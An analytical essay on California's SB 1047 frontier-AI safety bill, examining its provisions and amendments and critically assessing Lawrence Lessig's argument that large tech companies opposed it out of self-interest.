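# Lawrence Lessig's argument that Big Tech opposed California's SB 1047 out of self-interest

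## What SB 1047 required and who was fighting over it in August 2024

California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write, publish, and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, and to hire outside auditors to check that they followed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

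Some of the companies the bill would have covered fought it hard, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in its analysis that they had already committed to similar safeguards. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, an op-ed for The Nation, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) argued that they wanted their safety promises to stay unenforceable. Even if he was right about their motive, that does not settle whether California should have enacted the bill, because a self-interested company can oppose a bad law as easily as a good one.

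### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed an early version 32–1 on 21 May. On 15 August he proposed a long list of amendments. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate, which had to vote again because the text had changed, approved it 30–9 the next day. Those totals come from the California Chamber of Commerce's vote record (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener's press office gave slightly different ones, 49–15 for the Assembly in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 for the Senate in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

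Lessig's op-ed came out on 30 August. Both chambers had already passed the bill, so only Governor Newsom was left to persuade. He vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a successor bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a passage in which Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols but not that SB 1047 was the way to get them.

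### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, could also produce a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the operation counts, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

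In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office described the AI systems covered by SB 1047 as substantially more powerful than any then in existence (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*).

The duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included plain copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned versions. The definition oddly covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out the cheap modifications anyone can make to a downloaded model, though the developer's testing still had to address modifications of every kind.

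"Critical harm" was the bill's term for what developers had to guard against. It covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime
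- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The legislature did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the danger.

### What a developer had to do

Most of the bill's requirements applied before training started. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol.

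The legislature left much of the protocol's content to the company. The protocol had to set out protections that would, if they worked, satisfy the company's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. It had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for shutting the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and show the state's Attorney General the full version on request. It also had to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, but the bill did not make that guidance binding.

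"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down every copy or derivative "controlled by" the developer. That qualification matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer does not control copies running on other people's machines, so it did not have to shut them down.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Lessig calls SB 1047 "a protocol bill", which fairly describes most of it, but this prohibition went beyond procedure.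 In a dispute, a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have examined each developer's compliance every year. The auditor's report would have had to identify any violations and assess the company's internal controls, and the company would have had to publish a redacted copy. This requirement was added after April, when the version before the Judiciary Committee only suggested audits, including outside ones "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework".

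Besides the audits, the bill required two kinds of report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. The company also had to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Safety incidents included the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

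Under the bill's whistleblower section, a developer could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the rules. The same protection applied if they believed a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be covered. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks, as well as corporate officers. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates.

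The bill would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance under the act. Another part proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which depended on the legislature funding it.

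### Enforcement

The Attorney General could sue a developer for damages, a court order, and civil penalties. The bill capped the penalties for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps would be about $10 million and $30 million.

These penalties would have applied only from 2026, and only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company neglected its own safety protocol without causing such harm or danger, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction.

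To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

### What the August amendments changed

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes item by item. Calvin was a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, so he wrote as a supporter, but the bill's successive official summaries, collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), confirm his main explanations and add the new audit date.

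| | Before the amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" against it |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General and the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or imminent risk |
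| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No duties for anyone spending under $10 million |
| Specific tests | On paper before training | On record before release |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026, under binding rules for auditors |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

Most of this made life easier for developers. The last two rows did the opposite.

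The change in the first row matters most for what follows. "Reasonable assurance" concerns the result, because the developer has to be in a position to vouch for the model. "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, concerns whether the developer took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A company that took every sensible precaution and still had a disaster nobody could have foreseen would have a good defence under reasonable care but a weaker one under reasonable assurance. Calvin explained the switch by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm.

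Critics and defenders were therefore often discussing different versions of the bill. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that a group of House Democrats asked Newsom for a veto on the day of the amendments, before the amended text was available. Two weeks later, Lessig quoted the amended "reasonable care" wording in responding to objections from members of Congress. He had already supported the bill before it was softened. On 7 August, according to TIME, he joined three computer scientists in a letter calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

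Critics writing after the bill was amended were not necessarily working from the amended text. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the chamber and its allies sent to Assembly members on 23 August, acknowledged the amendments, discussed "reasonable care" and still opposed the bill outright. But it quoted the bill as requiring cloud companies to find out whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, while the text that passed uses the word "train".

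### The two sides, and Lessig

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, backed it from the start, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the August letter with them and Lessig. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a district council of the Iron Workers, small AI companies such as Imbue and Elicit, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated, was more guarded, but concluded after the amendments that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

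On the other side, the Judiciary Committee's April analysis listed nine opponents, all trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. By July, Meta and Google fiercely opposed the bill in their own names, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. OpenAI sent a letter opposing it in August, and Wiener replied on the 21st in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the open-source software organisation Mozilla also opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren and the former Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

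Lessig became known as a scholar of internet law and co-founded Creative Commons, whose free licences let authors share their work on terms they choose. He later focused on the influence of money on government. In a February 2024 interview with Battelle, *Why Can't We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?*, he worried about what AI was doing to public debate and elections. That year he also represented a group of OpenAI whistleblowers without pay. This gave him a closer view than most law professors had of how AI companies treat their own safety rules, but it also meant that his clients had an interest in the bill's whistleblower section. The author's note under his op-ed mentions his Harvard post and Change Congress, a nonprofit he co-founded, but not those clients.

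## Lessig's argument that the companies wanted safety to stay optional

Most of Lessig's op-ed answers objections to the bill from members of Congress. His argument about the companies' motive takes up only a few paragraphs near the start. In order, it runs:

1. The leaders of the big AI companies say that their most powerful models might soon be capable of grave harm, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
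2. Every company building models of that size would say it already has safety protocols.
3. SB 1047 mostly requires these companies to have protocols and follow them, and leaves the content largely up to them.
4. What the bill adds is outside auditors, and protection for employees who report that a company is ignoring its protocol.
5. So what the companies are resisting is being held to their word.

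In Lessig's own words, the opposition is "designed to ensure that safety is optional".

The fourth step omits other parts of the bill, which would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, introduced fines, and required companies to report safety incidents. A company could object to any of these without objecting to auditors.

### Two reasons to make the promises binding

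Lessig gives two reasons why a law requiring safety protocols wasn't redundant, even if the companies already had them. Some people in the industry admit that existing guidelines are often inadequate, and whistleblowers have revealed that some companies don't follow their own. He names no company and gives no example of either problem, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

A letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August supports the first reason. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some developers still had no safety protocol, that others had been vague about theirs, and that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies kept to their plans. These claims call for some caution because Anthropic was describing its competitors.

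The evidence for the second reason is thinner. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, testified to a Senate subcommittee about two weeks after the op-ed came out. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing. He also said that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. These claims describe bad priorities and weak security, but not a breach of a particular written protocol.

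Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher and one of Lessig's clients, had trouble giving specific examples on a podcast in June and said that confidentiality agreements made it "tricky", according to Gazetteer SF's *OpenAI whistleblowers are examining ‘every legal option’*. Lessig's claim is hard to assess because the people best placed to confirm it had signed agreements not to talk.

Lessig had seen something similar while representing the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. In the interview with Battelle, he said that Facebook's safety engineers kept recommending fixes and its leaders kept vetoing them. He concluded that competing companies need government as a check from outside the market. The Facebook case shows that safety staff can lose such arguments, but it is weak evidence of how often they lose them at AI companies.

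### A skipped test, with and without the bill

Suppose a company publicly promises to test every new model, before release, for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival launches early, and the company's managers panic and release their model without running the test.

No statute required that test in August 2024, so an employee who noticed that a company had skipped it had no specific violation to report. In the "Right to Warn" letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, current and former AI company employees wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Speaking out could also be expensive. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's policy put about $1.7 million of his vested equity at risk unless he signed an agreement not to disparage the company, according to Gazetteer SF. OpenAI's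 chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would.

Existing state law might still cover a misleading public statement by the company in this example, and if someone used the model in an attack, the victims could sue for negligence. But somebody would first have to find out about the missing test, and the negligence claim would come only after the attack.

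A developer that skipped the test would have violated several of SB 1047's requirements. The bill would have required each developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", to assess the model before release, and to record the tests and their results. Within 30 days of the release, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement giving the outcome of that assessment and listing the materials the officer had reviewed. If the developer had skipped the test, the officer would have had to admit that or hide it.

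Hiding a skipped test would have been risky. An auditor would have asked for the test records at the next yearly audit. An employee could have reported it to the Attorney General whatever their contract said, and the Attorney General could have published the complaint or asked a court to order the company to comply. But since the large fines depended on actual harm or an imminent threat, a company that skipped the test without causing either would probably have faced only a court order and bad press.

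There was also an easier way out, which was to change the promise. The bill allowed developers to modify their protocols and gave them 30 days to publish a material change. The company would still have had to assess the model's dangers somehow and take reasonable care, but it could have dropped this particular test. One criticism of the bill in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, is that relying on companies to assess their own risks could have produced superficial compliance. I.e., the bill was better at catching a broken promise than a weak one, so it answers Lessig's second reason more fully than his first. (The "no law" half of the example describes 2024. Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025, as the whistleblower support group AIWI records.)

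### The power of money

Lessig says politicians went along with the companies because of "the same-as-it-ever-was power of money in American politics". He cites no lobbying figures or donations and names no politician who changed position. The phrase makes more sense alongside his earlier books, in which he had spent more than a decade developing a theory of how money affects government.

In *Republic, Lost*, Lessig traces the failures of Congress to campaign finance and corporate lobbying. He argues that the framers of the US Constitution wanted Congress to depend on the people alone, but its members have come to depend on campaign money as well (Harvard Magazine's *Lawrence Lessig explains how money corrupts Congress* (2012) summarises the argument). In a later book, *Lesterland*, he describes a "money election" that candidates have to win before they have a chance with voters. The title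 comes from his observation that the funders who matter are about as rare as Americans named Lester.

Lessig's argument does not require bribery. In *The Founders Versus Funders*, a statement to US senators, he said he did not mean corruption "in the criminal sense". In *America, Compromised*, he goes further and blames "good souls" for the corruption of American institutions.

*Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) contains the most exact version of Lessig's theory. Lessig defines institutional corruption as an influence that weakens an institution by diverting it from its purpose or making it less able to achieve that purpose. The influence must be legal, or even ethical by current standards. It must also be "systemic", meaning regular and predictable, and "strategic", meaning that someone uses it to bring about the diversion. Lessig compares it to a magnet that pulls a compass needle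 away from north while leaving the needle free to move.

In the case of SB 1047, the industry's money, including money a politician hopes to receive later, could sway the legislature or the governor. A governor could sincerely believe a veto was right and still have been influenced by that money. The companies, however, would be using that influence deliberately. This connects the op-ed's two claims, that the companies want safety to stay optional and that their money helps them get their way.

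To apply the theory, though, you need evidence that industry money had an effect, and the op-ed doesn't supply any. Both chambers had just passed the bill by wide margins, which counts against the idea that money runs the legislature. The definition also leaves open whether an influence is bad overall. Lessig's example is the Washington Post, which "corrupted" the Nixon presidency by weakening it and damaging public trust in it, and he thinks this was fully justified. Similarly, evidence that industry money influenced the fate of SB 1047 would not show that the result was wrong.

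Lessig still argues against political money. In October 2026, in Chicago Booth Review's *The Case That Could End Super PACs*, he defended Maine's $5,000 cap on contributions to super PACs, political groups that can otherwise raise and spend without limit. AI money now plays a much bigger role in politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million going to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. But we can't infer from that spending what happened in Sacramento two years earlier.

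### Lessig's other statements in 2024

Lessig had made part of the argument about the companies' motives three weeks before the op-ed, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The four professors stressed how little the bill demanded. Companies would need no licence or permission to train a model, they would assess their own risks, and they would not be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for a catastrophe. The professors argued that the public couldn't rely on voluntary commitments when companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise", and cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation.

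He also argued that some AI models are too dangerous to give away. In an essay for The Economist that July, he accepted that people can learn from published model weights but said that for highly capable models the risk of misuse eventually becomes "clearly too great". The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* quotes this passage.

He was blunter in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, where he compared releasing weights to giving away a bomb you might not be able to defuse. Users can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model. Supporters of open release often point out that publishing code has made software more secure, because more people can find the flaws. Lessig called this argument "obviously fallacious" when applied to AI, and said nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving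 every country a bomb.

The bomb comparison assumes that an advanced model is more like a weapon than like Linux, which is the point in dispute. But Lessig's position was less absolute than the comparison suggests. He granted that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and said that open-source projects were the only way AI would be accessible in the developing world. He said he might stop worrying if chips had built-in off switches, users couldn't remove safeguards, and there were better ways of controlling AI systems. SB 1047 would not have required off switches in chips, and its shutdown rule did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

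These views matter because opponents said the bill would destroy open-source AI. Besides his work at Creative Commons, Lessig had sat on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two of the best-known groups defending software freedom and digital rights. You would expect someone with that history to oppose the bill, and nobody could plausibly say that he misunderstood open source or was hostile to it. Judging whether the bill banned open models also mostly required reading the statute, which he was trained to do.

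But I don't think his support should have reassured everyone. When he defended the bill in The Nation, he already believed that developers should not release the weights of the most capable models, so anyone who wanted those weights released had good reason to discount his assurances. His reputation in internet law also doesn't make him an authority on biological weapons or cyberattacks, where his three co-signatories' technical knowledge of AI counted for more.

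### Does the motive follow?

The biggest gap in the argument comes at the fifth step. Even if Lessig is right that audits and whistleblowers would have burdened the companies, it doesn't follow that the companies objected for that reason. A landlord who opposes rent control stands to lose money from it, but may also sincerely believe that it causes housing shortages. We can't tell which reason motivates the landlord just from knowing what they would lose.

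The companies gave other reasons. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable for AI development, and OpenAI said that regulation should be federal and that the bill created legal uncertainty. These could be excuses, but people who faced no compliance costs also objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill but that substantial problems remained. Lessig could reply that members of Congress depend on donors. But if every opponent counts as proof of the power of money, no evidence could count against his theory, and we can't learn anything about this bill from it.

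The four professors also argued that if the risks were really "science fiction", companies should have no problem with being accountable for them. This doesn't work either, because a company that was certain its model was harmless would still have had to pay auditors, keep records and perhaps defend itself in court.

A company that intends to keep its safety promises can still have reasons not to want them in law. It can revise a voluntary protocol whenever the science changes, while a legal duty brings arguments about what counts as "reasonable". Anthropic had come to think the bill was probably worthwhile, but it still worried about how the audits would work and thought the whistleblower protections could be abused. Lessig calls Anthropic's analysis "balanced and insightful", agrees with much of it, and concedes that the bill "isn't perfect". He says the other companies were afraid of the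 audits and whistleblower protections, but Google could have had honest doubts about them, as Anthropic did.

Nine trade associations already opposed the bill in April, when outside audits were still only a suggestion, so the audit requirement can't explain all of the opposition.

Lessig had interests of his own. Gazetteer SF reported that by June 2024 he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, and Fortune reported that in April 2025 he filed a motion for twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. It would be unfair to conclude from this that he backed the bill to help his clients, and equally unfair to conclude that the companies opposed it out of self-interest just because they had interests at stake.

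To get from cost to motive, you would need evidence of a different kind:

- internal documents in which executives discuss why they oppose the bill
- the changes their lobbyists asked for in private, and whether those targeted enforcement or something else
- whether companies dropped their opposition when legislators weakened enforcement
- how the same companies responded to other binding rules, especially federal ones

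The last of these is the easiest for outsiders to check. A company that sincerely wants Washington to regulate AI should support a federal law with real audits and penalties. If it opposes that law too, Lessig's explanation becomes much more plausible.

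## The opponents' objections and Lessig's replies

When Lessig defends the bill itself, he responds to members of Congress and barely addresses what the companies wrote. No opponent appears to have responded to the op-ed by name.

### Three letters from Congress

Lessig says members of Congress wrote the passages he quotes to Senator Wiener, but the letter to Wiener came from one member, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She sent it on 7 August, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published it. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Governor Newsom. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state Assembly.

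Lessig seems to have mixed up the first two letters. He quotes Lofgren word for word on NIST guidance, but he also quotes a complaint about "extreme misuse scenarios", a phrase she didn't use. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* quotes it from the letter to Newsom. A line about advanced models being "released as open source" isn't in Lofgren's letter either, and probably also comes from the letter to Newsom. Lessig also credits NIST with a report that Lofgren attributed to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a different federal agency.

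None of this damages his argument much, but the dates of the bill's drafts matter more. The version history in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists amended texts dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, so both letters dealt with the July draft, while Lessig answers them with the text that passed. His replies on liability and shutdown therefore make the letters look more careless than they were.

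In a letter written after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the new public reporting but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. They said the science couldn't support it and that the subject should be left to the federal government. Lessig doesn't mention this letter, which was the one a defender of the final bill most needed to answer.

### Rules before there were tests

Lofgren's first objection was that no standard evaluation could yet tell a developer with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. The bill, she wrote, still made developers "adhere" to guidance that did not exist. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that auditors would have no agreed benchmarks to audit against either.

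Lessig replies that this is "simply not true", because developers only had to "consider" such guidance, and NIST had begun to supply it. He is right about the text that passed. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) is more precise about NIST, which had published a detailed draft in July but no final guidance.

Most of the objection still applies after the verb is corrected, though. Suppose a company asks its model a few hundred questions about virology, decides the answers are no more useful than a textbook, and releases the model. An auditor would have to judge whether that test was good enough, and so would a court after a disaster. Neither would have an accepted standard to go by, and the company's freedom to ignore NIST wouldn't provide one.

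Wiener gave a better answer when he said that a legislature that waits for settled standards will never legislate. SB 1047 also let each company choose its own tests, which suited an immature science better than a fixed checklist would. And the largest developers had already promised the White House, and a summit in Seoul, that they would do this kind of testing. Those promises made it hard for the companies to call the tests impossible, but they are a weaker argument against Lofgren, who could consistently want companies to experiment with tests and still not want a state to attach liability to the results.

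### Harms that hadn't happened

Lofgren also argued that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight trade and policy groups called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and said that nobody had misused one of these models to cause mass casualties.

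Opponents complained that the bill neglected other risks. Lessig compares this to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't deal with floods, and notes that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year. These points answer the complaint. Newsom later signed 17 AI-related bills, including some on deepfakes and labelling, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call.

Lofgren also doubted that the danger from AI was real enough to justify the cost of the bill. The wildfire comparison doesn't answer this doubt, because everyone in California knows that wildfires happen, so Lessig also compares AI to bioengineering. He says there is little evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering either, and nobody takes that as a reason to leave it unregulated. When the potential harm is this large, it makes little sense to wait for it to happen before regulating.

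How much precaution is justified still depends on how likely the harm is, and for that Lessig relies on the companies' own warnings. He then asks when members of Congress became experts in AI. This jab is unfair, since Lessig isn't an expert in AI either, and Lofgren and Eshoo could point to fifteen hearings and a committee staff made up largely of scientists, engineers and policy specialists.

Other supporters did offer evidence. Wiener quoted an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biological weapons and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. In *Setting the Record Straight*, one bill sponsor's reply to the House members, Gandhi mentioned a study that found GPT-4 could be turned into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills.

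Later events have favoured Lessig's side of this dispute. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. That November the company disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Neither case was a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it, but the second showed that AI-run cyberattacks were no longer theoretical.

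### Liability for someone else's misuse

Open-source developers worried most that they would be held responsible for what strangers did with their models. In a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two other open-source AI organisations, Mozilla (2024) compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng similarly said in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that no AI builder could practically ensure that users would never cause harm on the scale the bill described. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response.

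Lessig rejects the objection that the bill would make developers liable "simply because" somebody misused a model. It only required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, and he asks what other industry may sell products that create such risks without facing regulation or liability. He accepts that open-source licences can reasonably protect developers from claims over ordinary economic losses, but he sees no good reason to extend that protection to mass casualties.

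The clause he quotes is less reassuring than he suggests. It covers derivatives, including copies on other people's computers, and it applies to "materially enabling" a critical harm as well as causing one. When a model enables a harm, somebody else usually commits it. The California Legislature also listed the removal of safeguards among the modifications whose risks developers had to test for. Misuse by other people was therefore one of the main things the clause covered.

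The bill would have held developers responsible for their own carelessness. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can plan attacks on power grids, and a criminal strips out the safeguards and uses it to do $600 million of damage. If the company had tested for this danger, found little and taken the same precautions as its competitors, it would have a good defence. If it had skipped the tests, or seen the results and released the model anyway, the Attorney General could sue, and the company could not escape liability simply by blaming the criminal. Lofgren did not mention that the developer had to be at fault, and Lessig did not mention how often someone else's misuse would lead to the lawsuit.

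Lofgren was also describing the stricter July draft, whose "reasonable assurance" standard Mozilla criticised as open-ended in its letter. Lessig doesn't mention that the wording he relies on was new.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more technical version of the objection. Software companies usually have contracts with their users, and California courts tend not to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract already covers. On that basis, the firm argued that the bill went well beyond existing law, while Lessig says the bill mostly codified it. The two are partly talking about different victims, because most people harmed by an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

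The bill probably would not have ended open releases of the models of 2024, which Lessig himself thought unlikely to be very dangerous. As models improved, however, it would have restricted open developers more than closed ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk could therefore have stopped a company from publishing a model that it could still offer as a monitored service.

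This is hard to reconcile with Lessig's claim that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models. He was replying to Lofgren's point about the NTIA report, which had advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them "at this time." Lessig agreed with that advice. But he had argued that same summer that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models, and in his view, restricting access to those models would have been one of the bill's benefits.

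As late as 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told Newsom that SB 1047 imposed liability "regardless of culpability", even though the bill had switched to a reasonable care standard. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), by contrast, welcomed many of the changes and raised a narrower problem, that the new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds without having to update them as AI proved safe.

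### Who can pull the plug

Lofgren warned that "kill switches" would destroy the businesses built around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. In CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that people would hesitate to write code if they thought the programs they built on might be deleted, and that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

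Lessig's best reply is that the shutdown duty applied only to models "controlled by" the developer. He is right about the bill's final text, so a university could have kept using any model it had downloaded.

In early August, it was still disputed whether the bill's shutdown requirement covered models outside a developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz read the July draft as requiring a shutdown capability for every covered model, because it took the words about control to apply only to derivatives. Wiener told Lofgren that a developer was responsible only for models in its possession, and an analysis for the California Assembly had interpreted an earlier draft the same way. The final text applied the words "controlled by a developer" to both covered models and derivatives, which removed the ambiguity and made Lofgren's objection weaker by the time Lessig answered it.

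His other replies are mixed. He says the bill didn't require a kill switch, only the ability to shut a model down, which to most people is the same thing. He then compares the requirement to circuit breakers in an electrical grid and argues that it would make businesses more willing to build on open models. But he has just explained that the requirement didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded. If so, businesses using those copies would have gained nothing from it.

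He also asks whether an entrepreneur would rather let a model cause mass casualties than see it switched off. An entrepreneur wouldn't, but the real worry would be a shutdown over a false alarm. That worry makes sense for a business that rents access to a model running on the developer's computers. The bill only partly addressed it, by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But a company that rents out a model can usually withdraw it anyway, so SB 1047 would have added less to this risk than Lofgren suggested.

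Andreessen Horowitz raised a security problem that Lessig doesn't discuss. A shutdown mechanism gives hackers another target, and the firm compared it to a backdoor in encryption. The comparison is weak for a company that can turn off its own servers. It would have been stronger if the bill had required developers to build switches into models they gave away.

### Regulating uses instead of models

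The R Street coalition mainly objected that SB 1047 regulated "model development instead of misuse". It argued that legislators should punish the people who do harm. Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already criminalised biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. They also argued that California couldn't stop someone in another state from releasing a model that Californians could download.

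Lessig never addresses this objection directly, but his remarks about negligence suggest he would answer that the law already expects manufacturers to take care, even when someone else might misuse the product. Relying on punishment also has a practical problem, because one more criminal charge won't deter a person willing to kill thousands, and most hackers could never come close to repaying a $500 million loss.

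Controls on physical tools are a more serious alternative for biological weapons, but a state could adopt them alongside SB 1047. They do not help against cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer.

Still, the coalition had identified a real drawback of regulating at the level of the model. The same model might help one person design a vaccine and another plan an attack, and its developer has to decide whether to release it before knowing who will use it. In his veto message, Newsom made the related objection that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

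### Vague duties

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng argued that leading researchers disagreed about which protections would be "appropriate", so developers couldn't know how to comply. He thought some would hire expensive lawyers and others would hold back their best models. He was especially worried about prosecution for perjury. The August amendments removed that threat but left the word "appropriate" in place.

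Lessig's only answer is that reasonable care is "the ordinary duty that everyone else bears". That's true, and drivers and doctors manage without a statute that lists every precaution. But courts have generations of cases about driving and medicine to help them decide what is reasonable, and they had none about frontier AI, so the first companies sued would have had to pay to find out what the standard meant.

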